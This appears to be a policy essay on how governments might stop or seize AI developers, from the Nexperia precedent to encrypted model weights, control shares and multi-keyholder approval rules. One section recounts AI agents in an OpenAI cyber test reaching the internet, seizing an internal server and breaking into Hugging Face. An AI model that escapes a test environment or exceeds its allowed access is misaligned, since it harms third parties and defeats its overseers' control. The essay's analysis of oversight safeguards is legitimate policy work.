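China got a much faster result from the Netherlands in 2025 by using trade. Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple chips for cars and electronics, has belonged to the Chinese technology group Wingtech since 2019. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, took a veto over the company's decisions under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 emergency law that no minister had ever invoked. The order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, operations or staff without permission for a year.

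When the Dutch government invoked the Goods Availability Act over Nexperia, it cited "serious governance shortcomings" that might leave Europe without the company's chips in an emergency (Government of the Netherlands, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). It later accused the chief executive of improperly moving assets, money and technology to a foreign entity (Government of the Netherlands, *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act*, 2025). The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the 1952 Act lets ministers act when they think it necessary and sets no criteria for that judgment.

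US export controls also gave the Dutch government a reason to take control of Nexperia. The United States had put Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, on an export blacklist in December 2024 and was about to extend the restrictions to any company that a blacklisted firm at least half owned. Orrick's *China’s Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026) describes a record of a June 2025 conversation in which US officials indicated that Nexperia would probably have to replace its chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, to get an exemption. Van Gerven's *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* (2025) notes that the ministry took control one day after it became clear that the rule would cover Nexperia.

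The government's motives look mixed. The timing suggests that Washington's rule mattered, and the government admitted in court that it had been preparing the order before the rule came out. But the concerns about Zhang had a basis. Nexperia's other managers went to the Enterprise Chamber, a business court in Amsterdam, which noted very large orders from a struggling Chinese company that Zhang had a stake in. On October 7 the court suspended him and put all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator. Wingtech complains that the court acted "in a single day" without hearing its side, according to Just Auto, and has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court.

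China responded within days. According to Nexperia, the Chinese commerce ministry barred the company's Chinese business from exporting certain products on October 4. Nexperia packaged many of its chips in China, and carmakers soon ran short of them. On November 1 the United States and China announced an arrangement to resume exports, and Washington then suspended its ownership rule for a year. On November 19, 46 days after the ban, Karremans suspended his order and called China's steps a "show of goodwill".

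Wingtech still did not get its company back. The minister suspended the order but did not revoke it, and Nexperia must still tell him about transfers of production or knowledge between its sites, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff. The court's measures also stayed in place. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation, which could last until August 2029, according to IO+'s *Chinese court freezes €270 million in Nexperia holdings* (2026).

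The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* says this is not an expropriation, because Wingtech's subsidiary still owns the shares and has lost its majority of votes only while the case lasts. That may be right under Dutch law, but as in the Turkish and Russian takeovers, legal title is worth little without control. The court also said that the minister's order played no part in its decision.

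Wingtech has reportedly begun the process for a treaty claim against the Netherlands. Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference* reports that Wingtech puts the damage at more than $8 billion. The treaty has no security exception, so the Dutch would have to argue that they faced a grave and imminent peril and had no milder way to prevent it. But Wolters Kluwer doubts that Wingtech could prove expropriation, because the minister had not blocked any of Nexperia's decisions. Onno Hennis, a lawyer quoted by Techzine, says the government could also blame the losses on the court. A government that seized an AI developer could use the same defense if a judge had appointed the new managers.

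The dispute has spread to other courts. Wingtech sued Nexperia in China for about 8 billion yuan, under a law against helping to carry out foreign sanctions, and a Chinese court froze Nexperia's shares in five subsidiaries there. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech in Amsterdam. On November 11, 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered further measures to shield Nexperia from its owner (Reuters, *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight*, 2026). The measures include making Wingtech withdraw some of its claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech says the ruling has no effect in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*).

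Nexperia "remains fractured along national lines", according to Reuters' *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*. An AI developer with data centers in several countries could split in the same way, but each side could hold a complete copy of the model.

China controlled supplies that the Dutch and their neighbors needed within weeks, and it was protecting a Chinese owner. The defenders of an American developer might lack both advantages. Taiwan makes the most advanced AI chips and the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, so either could hurt a seized American laboratory by cutting off supplies. But both depend on the United States for their defense and would be taking a large risk for a company that isn't theirs. Foreign pressure can also help cause a takeover, as it did in the Nexperia case, where Washington wanted the chief executive out.

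### Emergency notices and hidden purposes

Human rights treaties require governments to explain some emergency measures to other countries. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States joined in 1992, lets a government suspend certain rights when a proclaimed emergency threatens the life of the nation. The government must immediately tell the other members, through the UN secretary-general, which provisions it has suspended and why. The European Convention on Human Rights has a similar rule.

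A government could seize an AI developer without having to give notice under either treaty. The covenant does not protect property, so taking a company would not by itself require a notice. The European Convention protects property but lets governments restrict property rights in the public interest, even in normal times. When trustees took over Koza İpek in 2015, Turkey had no emergency to report. It filed a notice after the 2016 coup attempt and kept taking companies.

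A notice can still be useful because it commits a government to its reasons in writing. In 2001 Britain gave notice that it would detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. Its highest court ruled in 2004 that the policy was disproportionate and discriminatory, partly because it left British suspects who posed the same danger free. A court could likewise use a notice about a dangerous AI model to ask why the government had left a rival's equally capable model alone. However, Emilie Hafner-Burton, Laurence Helfer and Christopher Fariss found in 2011 that these notices come mostly from stable democracies, so the governments most likely to abuse an emergency may be the least likely to report it.

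Article 18 of the European Convention is a more direct rule against pretext. It forbids governments to restrict a right for any purpose the Convention does not allow. The leading case is *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017), about a former prime minister whom prosecutors detained on corruption charges after his party lost power. He said that one night in December 2013, officials secretly took him from his cell to the chief prosecutor, who pressed him for information about the former president's bank accounts and the death of an earlier prime minister.

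The European Court of Human Rights held that a government with both a proper and an improper purpose breaches Article 18 if the improper one predominates. This dominant-motive test differs from the but-for test that the US Supreme Court applied to the TikTok law. The European court found that the detainee's original arrest was mainly about the criminal case, but ruled by nine votes to eight that the main purpose of his detention had later become getting information out of him. It also abandoned the especially strict standard of proof it had used against Yukos.

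The court looks at how a government's purpose changes over time, so a seizure that began as an honest response to a dangerous AI model could become unlawful if the government kept the company for its own use after the danger had passed.

The United States does not belong to the Convention, so this would protect a developer in London or Paris but not one in San Francisco. It would also be slow. Merabishvili waited four years for the final ruling and stayed in prison on other convictions until 2020.

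### Would it help to tell Beijing?

On September 25, 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI risks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical statements. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a way for either side to promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The agreement does not address what either government does to its own companies.

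The United States and China still have to decide which AI incidents to report. Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. He says each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold.

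Suppose a president seized a developer and claimed that its model had nearly caused an international cyberattack. If he reported the incident to China through the channel, he would be telling a rival whose intelligence services might be able to disprove his story. If he didn't, critics could ask why he hadn't reported an incident serious enough to justify taking over a company. Officials would have to consider both risks before inventing an incident. But the messages would probably be secret, so the public might never learn whether he had sent one. China would also have little reason to defend an American company, and might prefer to keep what it knew for a later negotiation.

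Notifying other governments could also do harm. If Washington reported that the Pentagon now controlled a model capable of disabling a power grid, Beijing would conclude that its main rival had acquired a new weapon. It might raise its military readiness or take over its own developers in response. An American president could then cite China's reaction as a reason to keep control of the company.

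The two governments also have a history of distrust on this subject. When American officials raised the danger of runaway AI at talks in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed it as academic and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser at the time of the talks, said Beijing naturally sees American proposals to limit a capability "as being a trap".

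China's reaction would depend heavily on what the government did with the model. China would be fairly reassured to hear that officials had shut it down, but not that they had moved it to a military network. It would also have to believe the report of a shutdown, and neither country is likely to let the other's inspectors into its data centers to check.

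## Can the powers be made too narrow to be worth abusing?

Courts, legislatures and foreign governments mostly act after an official has decided to take over a developer. A legislature could also make a takeover less attractive in advance by creating a power that lets the government deal with a dangerous model but gives it little it would want for other reasons.

Narrower powers might deter abuse by reducing what a government could gain from it. A seizure looks worthwhile to a government when the chance that it lasts, multiplied by the value of control, exceeds the combined burden of compensation, lawsuits and lost votes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that control is worth 100, a seizure has a 50% chance of lasting, and the burden is 30. The expected value is 50, so the government has a reason to go ahead. If the law only lets it stop the AI model, and doing so is worth 20, the expected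 value at the same odds falls to 10. That is less than the burden of 30, so the government has no reason to act.

Officials might find a way around the limit, though. If they had a 50% chance of turning the narrow power into full control, the average prize would be 60 and its expected value 30, the same as the cost. The limit therefore has to hold more than half the time. It would have to hold much more often against a desperate leader, such as one who expected to go to prison after losing an election. If control were worth 1,000 to him, even a 5% chance of getting around the limit would make the attempt worthwhile.

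### Stopping a model without taking it

An order that only requires containment, like most of those the AI Kill Switch Act provides for, doesn't give officials the model's weights or a password. If the company disobeys, the law should rely on fines and court orders, because a right to send in officials would let the government use disobedience to gain control.

An even milder trigger would give the company incentives to change what it works on, without giving the government any control over it. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes thresholds for when automated AI research becomes dangerous. A company that crossed one would get incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

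A hostile official can still abuse an order to stop, by using it to punish a critic or by demanding something for lifting it. The export controls of June 2026 ended with a bargain. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 after 19 days, after agreeing to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. These commitments sound reasonable and relate to the stated danger. But the two sides negotiated in private, and "coordinate" could mean anything from a phone call before a launch to a government say in what the company builds.

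The Atlantic Council article proposes that an emergency order require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm, sent to congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless the government had new evidence. Barring officials from demanding anything that doesn't reduce the danger described in the finding would also help, as would making them publish whatever the company agrees to.

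A government can also use a narrow power to bargain for a broader one. The U.S. government got its golden share in U.S. Steel while reviewing a Japanese company's purchase of the steelmaker. Lincicome (2025), in *Yes, Trump Just Nationalized U.S. Steel*, describes the share as perpetual and cites a report that it also lets the president name one of the three independent directors and veto the other two. The power to review one sale gave presidents a permanent say in how the company is run, though "nationalized" is too strong a word for this.

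A company in financial trouble might give up more. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve used an emergency lending law to rescue the insurer AIG with an $85 billion loan, and took a 79.9% stake in return. A judge ruled in 2015 that the law hadn't allowed the Fed to demand the stake. But he awarded the shareholders nothing because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan, and an appeals court later threw out their claim.

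A long containment order could put an AI developer under similar pressure. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about $70 billion in commitments falling due within a year, mostly for computing, and $132 billion in cash and investments. Anthropic could therefore hold out for a while, but a smaller developer might not.

Leicht observes in *Locked Down* that American interventions in AI often get partly reversed, but "something usually sticks". Congress could try to prevent this by making containment the only step the government may take against a developer because of a capability finding. A president who went further would be acting against the will of Congress, where his legal position is weakest. A 1978 law contained a similar clause about wiretapping for foreign intelligence. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the president's lawyers argued that Congress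 had overridden it by authorizing military force. Such a clause would help a developer in court but wouldn't guarantee a win.

### Locking the weights

Containment leaves the weights with the developer, which may not be enough if thieves could steal them or the developer might secretly keep running the model. A law could require the developer to encrypt the weights and divide the key among several holders. Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to split a key so that any three of five holders can rebuild it, while any two learn nothing about it. The five might be the developer, a court, an office of Congress, a testing board and an allied government.

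Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the idea to a multinational project, aiming to stop the United States from taking it over once it succeeds. Nine suggested founding members would each hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of them, or six, would have to agree to unlock the model. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centers. Forethought presents this as work in progress and proposes splitting the weights only "if technically feasible".

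The main technical difficulty is that a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model. If six countries unlocked it for medical research, the country hosting the computers could try to copy it. The lock therefore has to protect the weights while the model is running, and several recent designs attempt this:

- OPAQUE, a computer security company, released a standard in September 2026 that keeps weights encrypted until the receiving hardware proves that it meets the developer's conditions. The developer can later withdraw access. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) notes that OPAQUE says it ran the procedure on real chips, but that the public test suite uses synthetic evidence and skips the cryptographic check of the AI chip.
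- *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a model that runs in pieces on many participants' computers, so that nobody holds all of it. The pieces keep changing in step with each other, which means that pieces copied at different times don't fit together.
- *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes chips that encrypt a model's weights during training. Researchers could test the model, but couldn't deploy it elsewhere until an oversight body issued a key.

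A government that has seized a data center is a much stronger attacker than an ordinary thief, because it can keep the chips and question the staff for months. Help Net Security points out that physical attacks on this kind of chip are real, and that a valid signature doesn't show whether an attacker has already extracted the key. *Unextractable Protocol Models* assumes that no attacker or group of attackers controls more than a small share of the computing required, which would be false if a government seized most of the participants' machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that security against the most capable states could take many years to develop.

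A developer may also need the government's help to protect its model weights. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organization RAND that stopping determined states from stealing weights may be impossible without that help. The officials guarding the weights against foreign spies would then be well placed to take them.

Physical access is therefore a serious objection to relying on locks alone. But breaking into sealed hardware should take much longer than the half hour or so it takes to copy an unprotected model, and it requires specialists who would know they were breaking the law. That gives a judge more time to act and someone a chance to refuse or leak. The locks have to cover every backup and be in place before the dispute starts.

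A badly designed lock could make a seizure easier. If one agency held a master key, it could disable a developer remotely or unlock a copy for itself. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that no single government, company or regulator should control such mechanisms, and that the rules for them should expire unless renewed.

### If someone has to run the model

Switching a model off doesn't help if the government needs its abilities. If foreign hackers were exploiting flaws in the power grid's software that only one developer's model could find, the government could have an urgent reason to want that model running. A developer might keep such a model from the public because it is so good at finding these flaws. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* goes too far in arguing that this concedes "the central premise behind state control", since limiting who can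 use a product doesn't settle who should own it.

It would usually be enough for the company to run the model on the government's behalf. For example, officials could send it the grid's software, and the company could send back a list of flaws without handing over any weights. This gives the government more than containment does, but in the temptation model the prize can rise from 20 to 60 before a seizure looks worthwhile, which leaves some room for limited services like this.

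It wouldn't work if the company refused, or if its leaders were part of the danger. A court could then appoint another operator, perhaps a rival developer. If the state still had to take over, the law could try to limit what it did next.

The most important limits would be bans on retraining the model and on using it in weapons or to monitor citizens. Retraining could remove the model's tendency to refuse harmful orders. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that a conflict like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon does not arise when the government controls the weights, so a statute would have to set the limits that the developer's contract otherwise would.

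Officials could get around a ban by labeling domestic surveillance as foreign intelligence, or by using the seized model's answers to train a new one, so the ban should also cover successor models. Courts could also exclude evidence that the government obtained through a prohibited use, which would make surveillance less useful for prosecuting opponents.

Congress can't foresee every use of a seized model. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that the executive branch should need the legislature's consent for major deployments, as it does for senior appointments. This would stop officials from moving a seized model from grid defense to the immigration police without consent, but only if they admitted that the move was a new deployment.

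Permanent logs would make that harder to hide. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* recommends keeping comprehensive logs of the government's AI use and treating them as federal records. Software would flag suspicious behavior to special courts or congressional committees. AI systems automatically record much of what they do, which makes them easier to audit than officials in that respect. But a government with the weights could run a second copy without logging. Hardware that decrypted the model only while logging was on would help, though it would have the same weaknesses as any other lock.

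A law could also guarantee employees of a seized company the right to resign, join a competitor and speak to Congress, which would make it harder for the government to build the next model. Forethought suggests that researchers organize a coalition around uses of AI they would refuse to support, with each person pledging individually to avoid antitrust problems. A government might respond by offering large bonuses or pressuring rivals not to hire anyone who left. The threat to resign will also become less effective as AI systems do more of the research.

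Finally, the law could return the company to its owners on a fixed date unless Congress approved an extension. This would limit the government's influence over future models, but it wouldn't recover copies of the current one.

Forethought recommends preparing a template now for a government-led AI project that includes mandatory outside audits and a board that represents several interests. A government would probably design such a project during a crisis, when people tend to use whatever plan is available.

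### The two shares that control Anthropic

Limits on a capability trigger apply only when the government uses that trigger. The government could instead take a company's shares under its general power to take private property for public use, and compensate the shareholders. This would normally be very expensive, but *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) argues that control of an AI developer might cost far less than the developer is worth.

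He starts with a company that has 100 million ordinary shares worth $2 each. Buying all of them would cost $200 million, but a government could get control by buying 51% for $102 million. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, separates control from economic value much more sharply. One "Class T" share, held by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board. One "Class F" share, held by a company belonging to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. Neither share has any claim to Anthropic's economic value.

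A government that took both shares could choose the whole board. Porcaro thinks the compensation would probably be more than zero, because control has value, but could be far below the company's $1.4 trillion target valuation.

The government might need only the Class T share. The Business Times reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* says it can also remove them. Whoever held that share could replace most of the board, which could then replace the chief executive. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the filing says that if someone not bound by the company's mission obtained the share, directors would still have to follow provisions on its public benefit purpose. But directors chosen by the Pentagon could argue that a stronger army benefits the public.

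In the temptation model, if easier control cut the total cost from 30 to 10, a full seizure would look worthwhile once its chance of lasting exceeded 10%, rather than 30%.

A court might not allow such a cheap purchase. The president would need legal authority to take the shares, and Porcaro expects lawsuits, departing engineers and skeptical judges. Courts usually base compensation on what the owner lost, which helps the government if the trust earns nothing from its shares. The ordinary shareholders could argue that they lost value too. Porcaro thinks their case may be surprisingly weak, partly because Anthropic has warned them that the trust may act against their financial interests. But a judge might reasonably answer that accepting the risk of a trust with a public mission did not mean accepting the risk of government control.

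Other developers also separate votes from ownership, but less completely. Porcaro notes that Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes, and that the nonprofit controlling OpenAI holds 26% of the company's stock but appoints the entire board. Taking either stake would be expensive, though a government might try to take only the nonprofit's right to appoint directors.

Giving every share one vote would make Anthropic much more expensive to take over, since 51% of it would cost $714 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. But concentrated control helped Anthropic refuse the Pentagon's terms in February 2026. Ordinary investors might have told it to accept them to protect its revenue.

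A company could try to keep the first effect without the second by making its control shares lapse if a government takes them and pass their votes to the ordinary shareholders. The government would then have to buy ordinary stock to get control. Anthropic's founders can already cancel the Class F share by a supermajority vote, according to The Business Times, but the trust would still elect most of the board. Congress could override a lapse clause, and a court might refuse to enforce one written to defeat a lawful taking. The clause also wouldn't protect against pressure on the people who hold the shares. A majority of the seven founders decides how to vote the Class F share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so a government could control that vote by persuading or threatening four of them.

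In *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom recommends wide international shareholding and stronger protection against expropriation. If a government took all of a company's shares, investors in many countries would have a reason to object. But if it took only two control shares, foreign investors would formally keep everything they owned. Their shares would be a better obstacle to a takeover if they carried enough votes to decide who ran the company, but Washington might reject that arrangement as a security risk.

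## Do safeguards against pretext make triggers useless in a real emergency?

A law that makes it hard to seize an AI developer on a pretext also gives more people a chance to say no when the danger is real. The law fails if a safeguard stops a justified intervention or delays it until it no longer helps (a *blocked emergency*). It also fails if a pretextual intervention gets past every safeguard (an *approved pretext*). Most safeguards reduce approved pretexts but risk more blocked emergencies.

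| Safeguard | How it stops a pretext | How it can block a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Test rules fixed in advance | Officials can't choose the scoring rule afterwards | A new kind of danger may not fit the test |
| Technical certification | A minister can't act on an invented score | Testers may be slow, or the developer may stall them |
| Hearing before a judge | The developer can point out mistakes | A warned developer can hide a copy |
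| Vote in the legislature | The president may need opponents' support | Members may be away or vote on party lines |

Better evidence can reduce both errors. A second team's rerun of a test may expose a false alarm or convince a skeptical judge that the danger is real. But the rerun takes time, and in a fast emergency a late approval is as bad as a refusal.

### Three keyholders

Suppose a president can take control of a developer only with the approval of independent keyholders, such as a judge, the head of a testing board and an opposition leader. Each approves a takeover 95% of the time in a real emergency and 40% of the time when the emergency is a pretext. These numbers are invented to illustrate how much depends on the voting rule.

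| Approval needed from | Real emergencies approved | Pretexts approved |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder, with no others | 95% | 40% |
| Any two of three | 99% | 35% |
| All three | 86% | 6% |

The chance that all three approve a pretext is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%. Under the two-of-three rule, a pretext also passes when exactly two approve, which adds 3 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6, or about 29%, for a total of about 35%. Both errors are less likely under this rule than with a single keyholder, because at least two people have to be wrong.

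Choosing between two approvals and three is harder. If 20 of 100 requests are pretexts, requiring a third approval stops about 6 more pretexts but blocks about 11 more real emergencies. The third approval is worth requiring only if an approved pretext does nearly twice as much harm as a blocked emergency, which is easy to believe when the president asks to run the company but much less plausible when he asks to switch a model off for three days.

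Keyholders may also be unreachable. If each has a 90% chance of being reachable within an hour, the chance that all three approve action in a real emergency within that hour falls from 86% to 63%. The chance that at least two approve falls only to 94%.

All these figures assume the keyholders make their mistakes independently. But they might all rely on one intelligence briefing, written by people who work for the president. Suppose the briefing is so convincing in 35% of pretexts that each keyholder is as likely to approve as in a real emergency. In the other 65%, the briefing is weak and each keyholder approves about 10% of the time.

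Each keyholder still approves about 40% of pretexts, so their individual records would look the same as before. But all three now approve 30% of pretexts instead of 6%. If they still judge real emergencies independently, the rule still blocks action in 14% of them, so the country keeps the full drawback of requiring three approvals but loses most of the benefit. Adding keyholders would not solve this. Ten people with the same briefing would unanimously approve 21% of pretexts, and they would block action in 40% of real emergencies.

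Giving each keyholder different evidence would help more. The testing board could run its own test, the judge could read the developer's logs, and the opposition leader could question the engineers.

### How fast was the Hugging Face attack?

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives some idea of how much time a government would have. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | Event |
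|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity by agents in a cyber test, but staff let the test continue |
| July 8 | Agents in a later test reach the public internet |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 19 | Another alert goes off inside OpenAI |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
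| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |
| July 23 | Staff report that everything running the main model's family has shut down |
| July 29 | OpenAI shuts down one more version, which it had missed |

No government could have stopped the break-in by ordering OpenAI to act, because nobody knew whose models to stop. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it still didn't know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI linked the break-in to its models nine days after it began. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its own systems by then.

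These dates are disputed. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* cites a Reuters story in which two people said OpenAI recognized its agent on July 16, four days earlier than OpenAI's own report says. OpenAI told Reuters that the story contained inaccuracies but did not specify them.

The models in the attack also did in hours what would have taken a human hacker weeks, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). A minister could not act fast enough to interrupt an attack like that, even if an emergency power had no safeguards. In the first hours, the outcome depends on the victim's defenses and the developer's monitoring.

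Earlier warnings would have given a government much more time. The June 27 alert came two weeks before the break-in. On July 5, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal server that distributes software. Staff took the server offline and fixed some weaknesses, but cyber tests resumed on July 7, and agents were on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as missed warnings.

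OpenAI had no general duty to tell the US government about any of them. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) notes that Congress has passed no law on reporting AI incidents and that state laws don't cover what happened at Hugging Face. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* likewise complains that policymakers know only what the companies choose to disclose.

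The AI Kill Switch Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, might not have helped much. Even if its 15-day reporting deadline had run from the June 27 alert, the report would have been due on July 12, in the middle of the break-in. The bill also exempts structured testing and covers only systems offered to outsiders. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A badly drafted definition can block a justified intervention before any judge or keyholder sees it. The bill was still in committee on November 26, though its sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, wants it passed before this Congress ends.

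The speed of earlier cases suggests which safeguards could have run in time if OpenAI had refused to stop its models on July 20.

| Safeguard | How long it has taken | Date if it had begun on July 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative vote | 1 day (British Steel) to 7 days (Canada) | July 21–27 |
| Temporary court order | 1 or 2 days at best, 27 days for Anthropic | July 21 to August 16 |
| Full technical account | 37 days (OpenAI's own report) | August 26 |
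| Final court ruling | 55 days (steel mills) | September 13 |

OpenAI itself took three days to report that the models were shut down and nine to find the last version. That was ample time for calls to three keyholders and a quick hearing. It was too short for a thorough technical investigation, but the government didn't need one to order a stop, and it had no apparent need to run OpenAI's models.

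Washington moved slowly. On July 23, a White House official said President Trump's technology adviser had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing on July 31.

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a power immediately to solve a cyber intrusion, and "far more likely" that it would use it wrongly. He is right about the break-in at Hugging Face, but agents were still gaining control of parts of OpenAI's own network on July 19, six days after that break-in ended. If someone had identified the models on July 16, there would still have been harmful activity to stop.

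This was also a fairly easy case because the victim was technically skilled, the developer cooperated, and nobody died. A government should not assume that all three will be true next time.

### Trust the executive, or let it break the law?

In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that judges and legislators should largely defer to the executive in an emergency because it has better information and can act quickly and in secret. They accept that the executive will make mistakes, but doubt that judges, who know less and act later, can identify them. They also reject the common worries that panic makes governments reliably overreact and that emergency powers only grow.

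Their argument is a serious objection to weak safeguards. A keyholder who approves whatever the president asks will approve pretexts as readily as real emergencies, and so adds only delay. If judges do the same in a crisis, a hearing may even do harm by making a pretext look legitimate.

Posner and Vermeule rely on elections and public opinion to discipline the executive. These checks work badly against the seizure people fear most, in which a leader takes over a developer so that he won't have to worry about elections.

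The two professors also supply an argument for safeguards in "The Credible Executive" (2007). They write that a well-meaning president whom the public doesn't trust may choose to bind himself, for example by appointing members of the other party or asking an independent commission to check his claims, because people will then believe him. After the dispute with Anthropic, a president who announced a real AI emergency could face the same distrust. Engineers would have to decide whether to help him, and foreign governments whether to shut down their own copies of a model. Approval from someone who could have refused might speed up their response.

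In "Chaos and Rules" (2003), Oren Gross, another law professor, proposes keeping the law strict and accepting that officials may sometimes have to break it. They would then have to openly admit what they did and explain why. The public would decide whether to forgive or punish them, for instance through a vote in the legislature, a jury's verdict or an election. In 1807, for example, after a British warship attacked an American one, President Thomas Jefferson bought military supplies without authority while Congress was away. He told Congress when it returned, and it approved the spending.

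If Gross is right, a strict law does less harm in an extreme emergency than it seems to. A president with 20 minutes to save the power grid could break the law and expect to be forgiven, so the law would not need an exception that a less honest president could also use.

But the plan depends on a believable threat of punishment. In 2024 the US Supreme Court gave former presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. Presidents can also pardon their subordinates for federal crimes. That leaves impeachment and elections, and a president who controlled a leading AI developer might be able to influence both. Gross's approach is therefore much safer for an illegal order to stop a model than for an illegal seizure, because stopping a model doesn't weaken the public's ability to judge the president.

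Speed also matters much more for stopping a model than for taking over its developer. A model that is breaking into hospitals does more harm every hour. A takeover is slow anyway, since the new managers have to learn how the company works and persuade its engineers to stay. Once the model is off, a few days of argument about who should run the company will usually do little harm. So even someone who accepts everything Posner and Vermeule say about haste can support stopping the model quickly and taking over the company slowly.

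### Stop first, take control later

A law could separate the two decisions. The time limits here are only suggestions.

1. An official orders the developer to stop the model and preserve every copy and log. The official needs specific evidence of serious danger but not proof. One signature is enough for 72 hours.
2. Any two of three keyholders can extend the stop to a total of 14 days. The government still gets no copy of the model and no right to use it.
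3. To take control, the government needs a technical body to certify both the danger and the need for more than a stop. A judge must also hear the developer, and the legislature must vote for control for a fixed period.
4. If any of these three says no, the government doesn't get control. The stop ends on schedule unless there is new evidence.

A stop can require less evidence than a seizure because a wrong stop is usually easier to undo. Suppose the three keyholders come from the technical body, the court and the legislature, and each institution later decides as its keyholder did. With the earlier figures, and ignoring the effect of any shared briefing, 99 of 100 real emergencies would get the longer stop, and 86 would lead to control if the government asked for it. In the 13 that got the stop but not control, the model would still be off for two weeks. Of 100 pretexts, 35 would lead to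 the longer stop and 6 to control.

People with different views on AI regulation agree that lawmakers should settle such rules in advance. Arguing for his bill, Lieu writes that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure". The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, which focuses more on the risk from officials, calls for limits on the trigger, scope and duration of any AI emergency power. It warns that many state laws count "man-made" events as disasters and let governors commandeer private property. Developers might therefore have to fear governors as well as the president. Pennsylvania's voters limited their governor's emergencies to 21 days without legislative approval, but only after they had seen the problem during the Covid emergency.

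The Cato Institute also argues that a developer's internal warning should not trigger emergency powers until someone independent has examined it. This is a good rule for taking control of a developer, but it seems too strict for a 72-hour stop. The June 27 alert at OpenAI was an internal warning, and an outside review might not have finished before the break-in. The stop could have been limited to the cyber test, so ordinary customers would not have noticed it.

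The June export controls show how quickly an official can already act. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed them by letter on June 12, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), and the German broadcaster DW reported that they lasted 18 days. Under the two-stage design, Lutnick would have needed two keyholders' approval by June 15, and without new evidence the order would have ended on June 26. These requirements would hardly have delayed the controls, but Lutnick would have had to show someone outside the administration what the researchers had found.

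The keyholder figures don't include the harm this design could do. A two-week stop could badly hurt a company and everyone who depends on its models, including hospitals and other companies' security teams. The official should therefore have to consider a partial stop first, such as turning off a model's internet access or one dangerous tool.

### A model that copies itself

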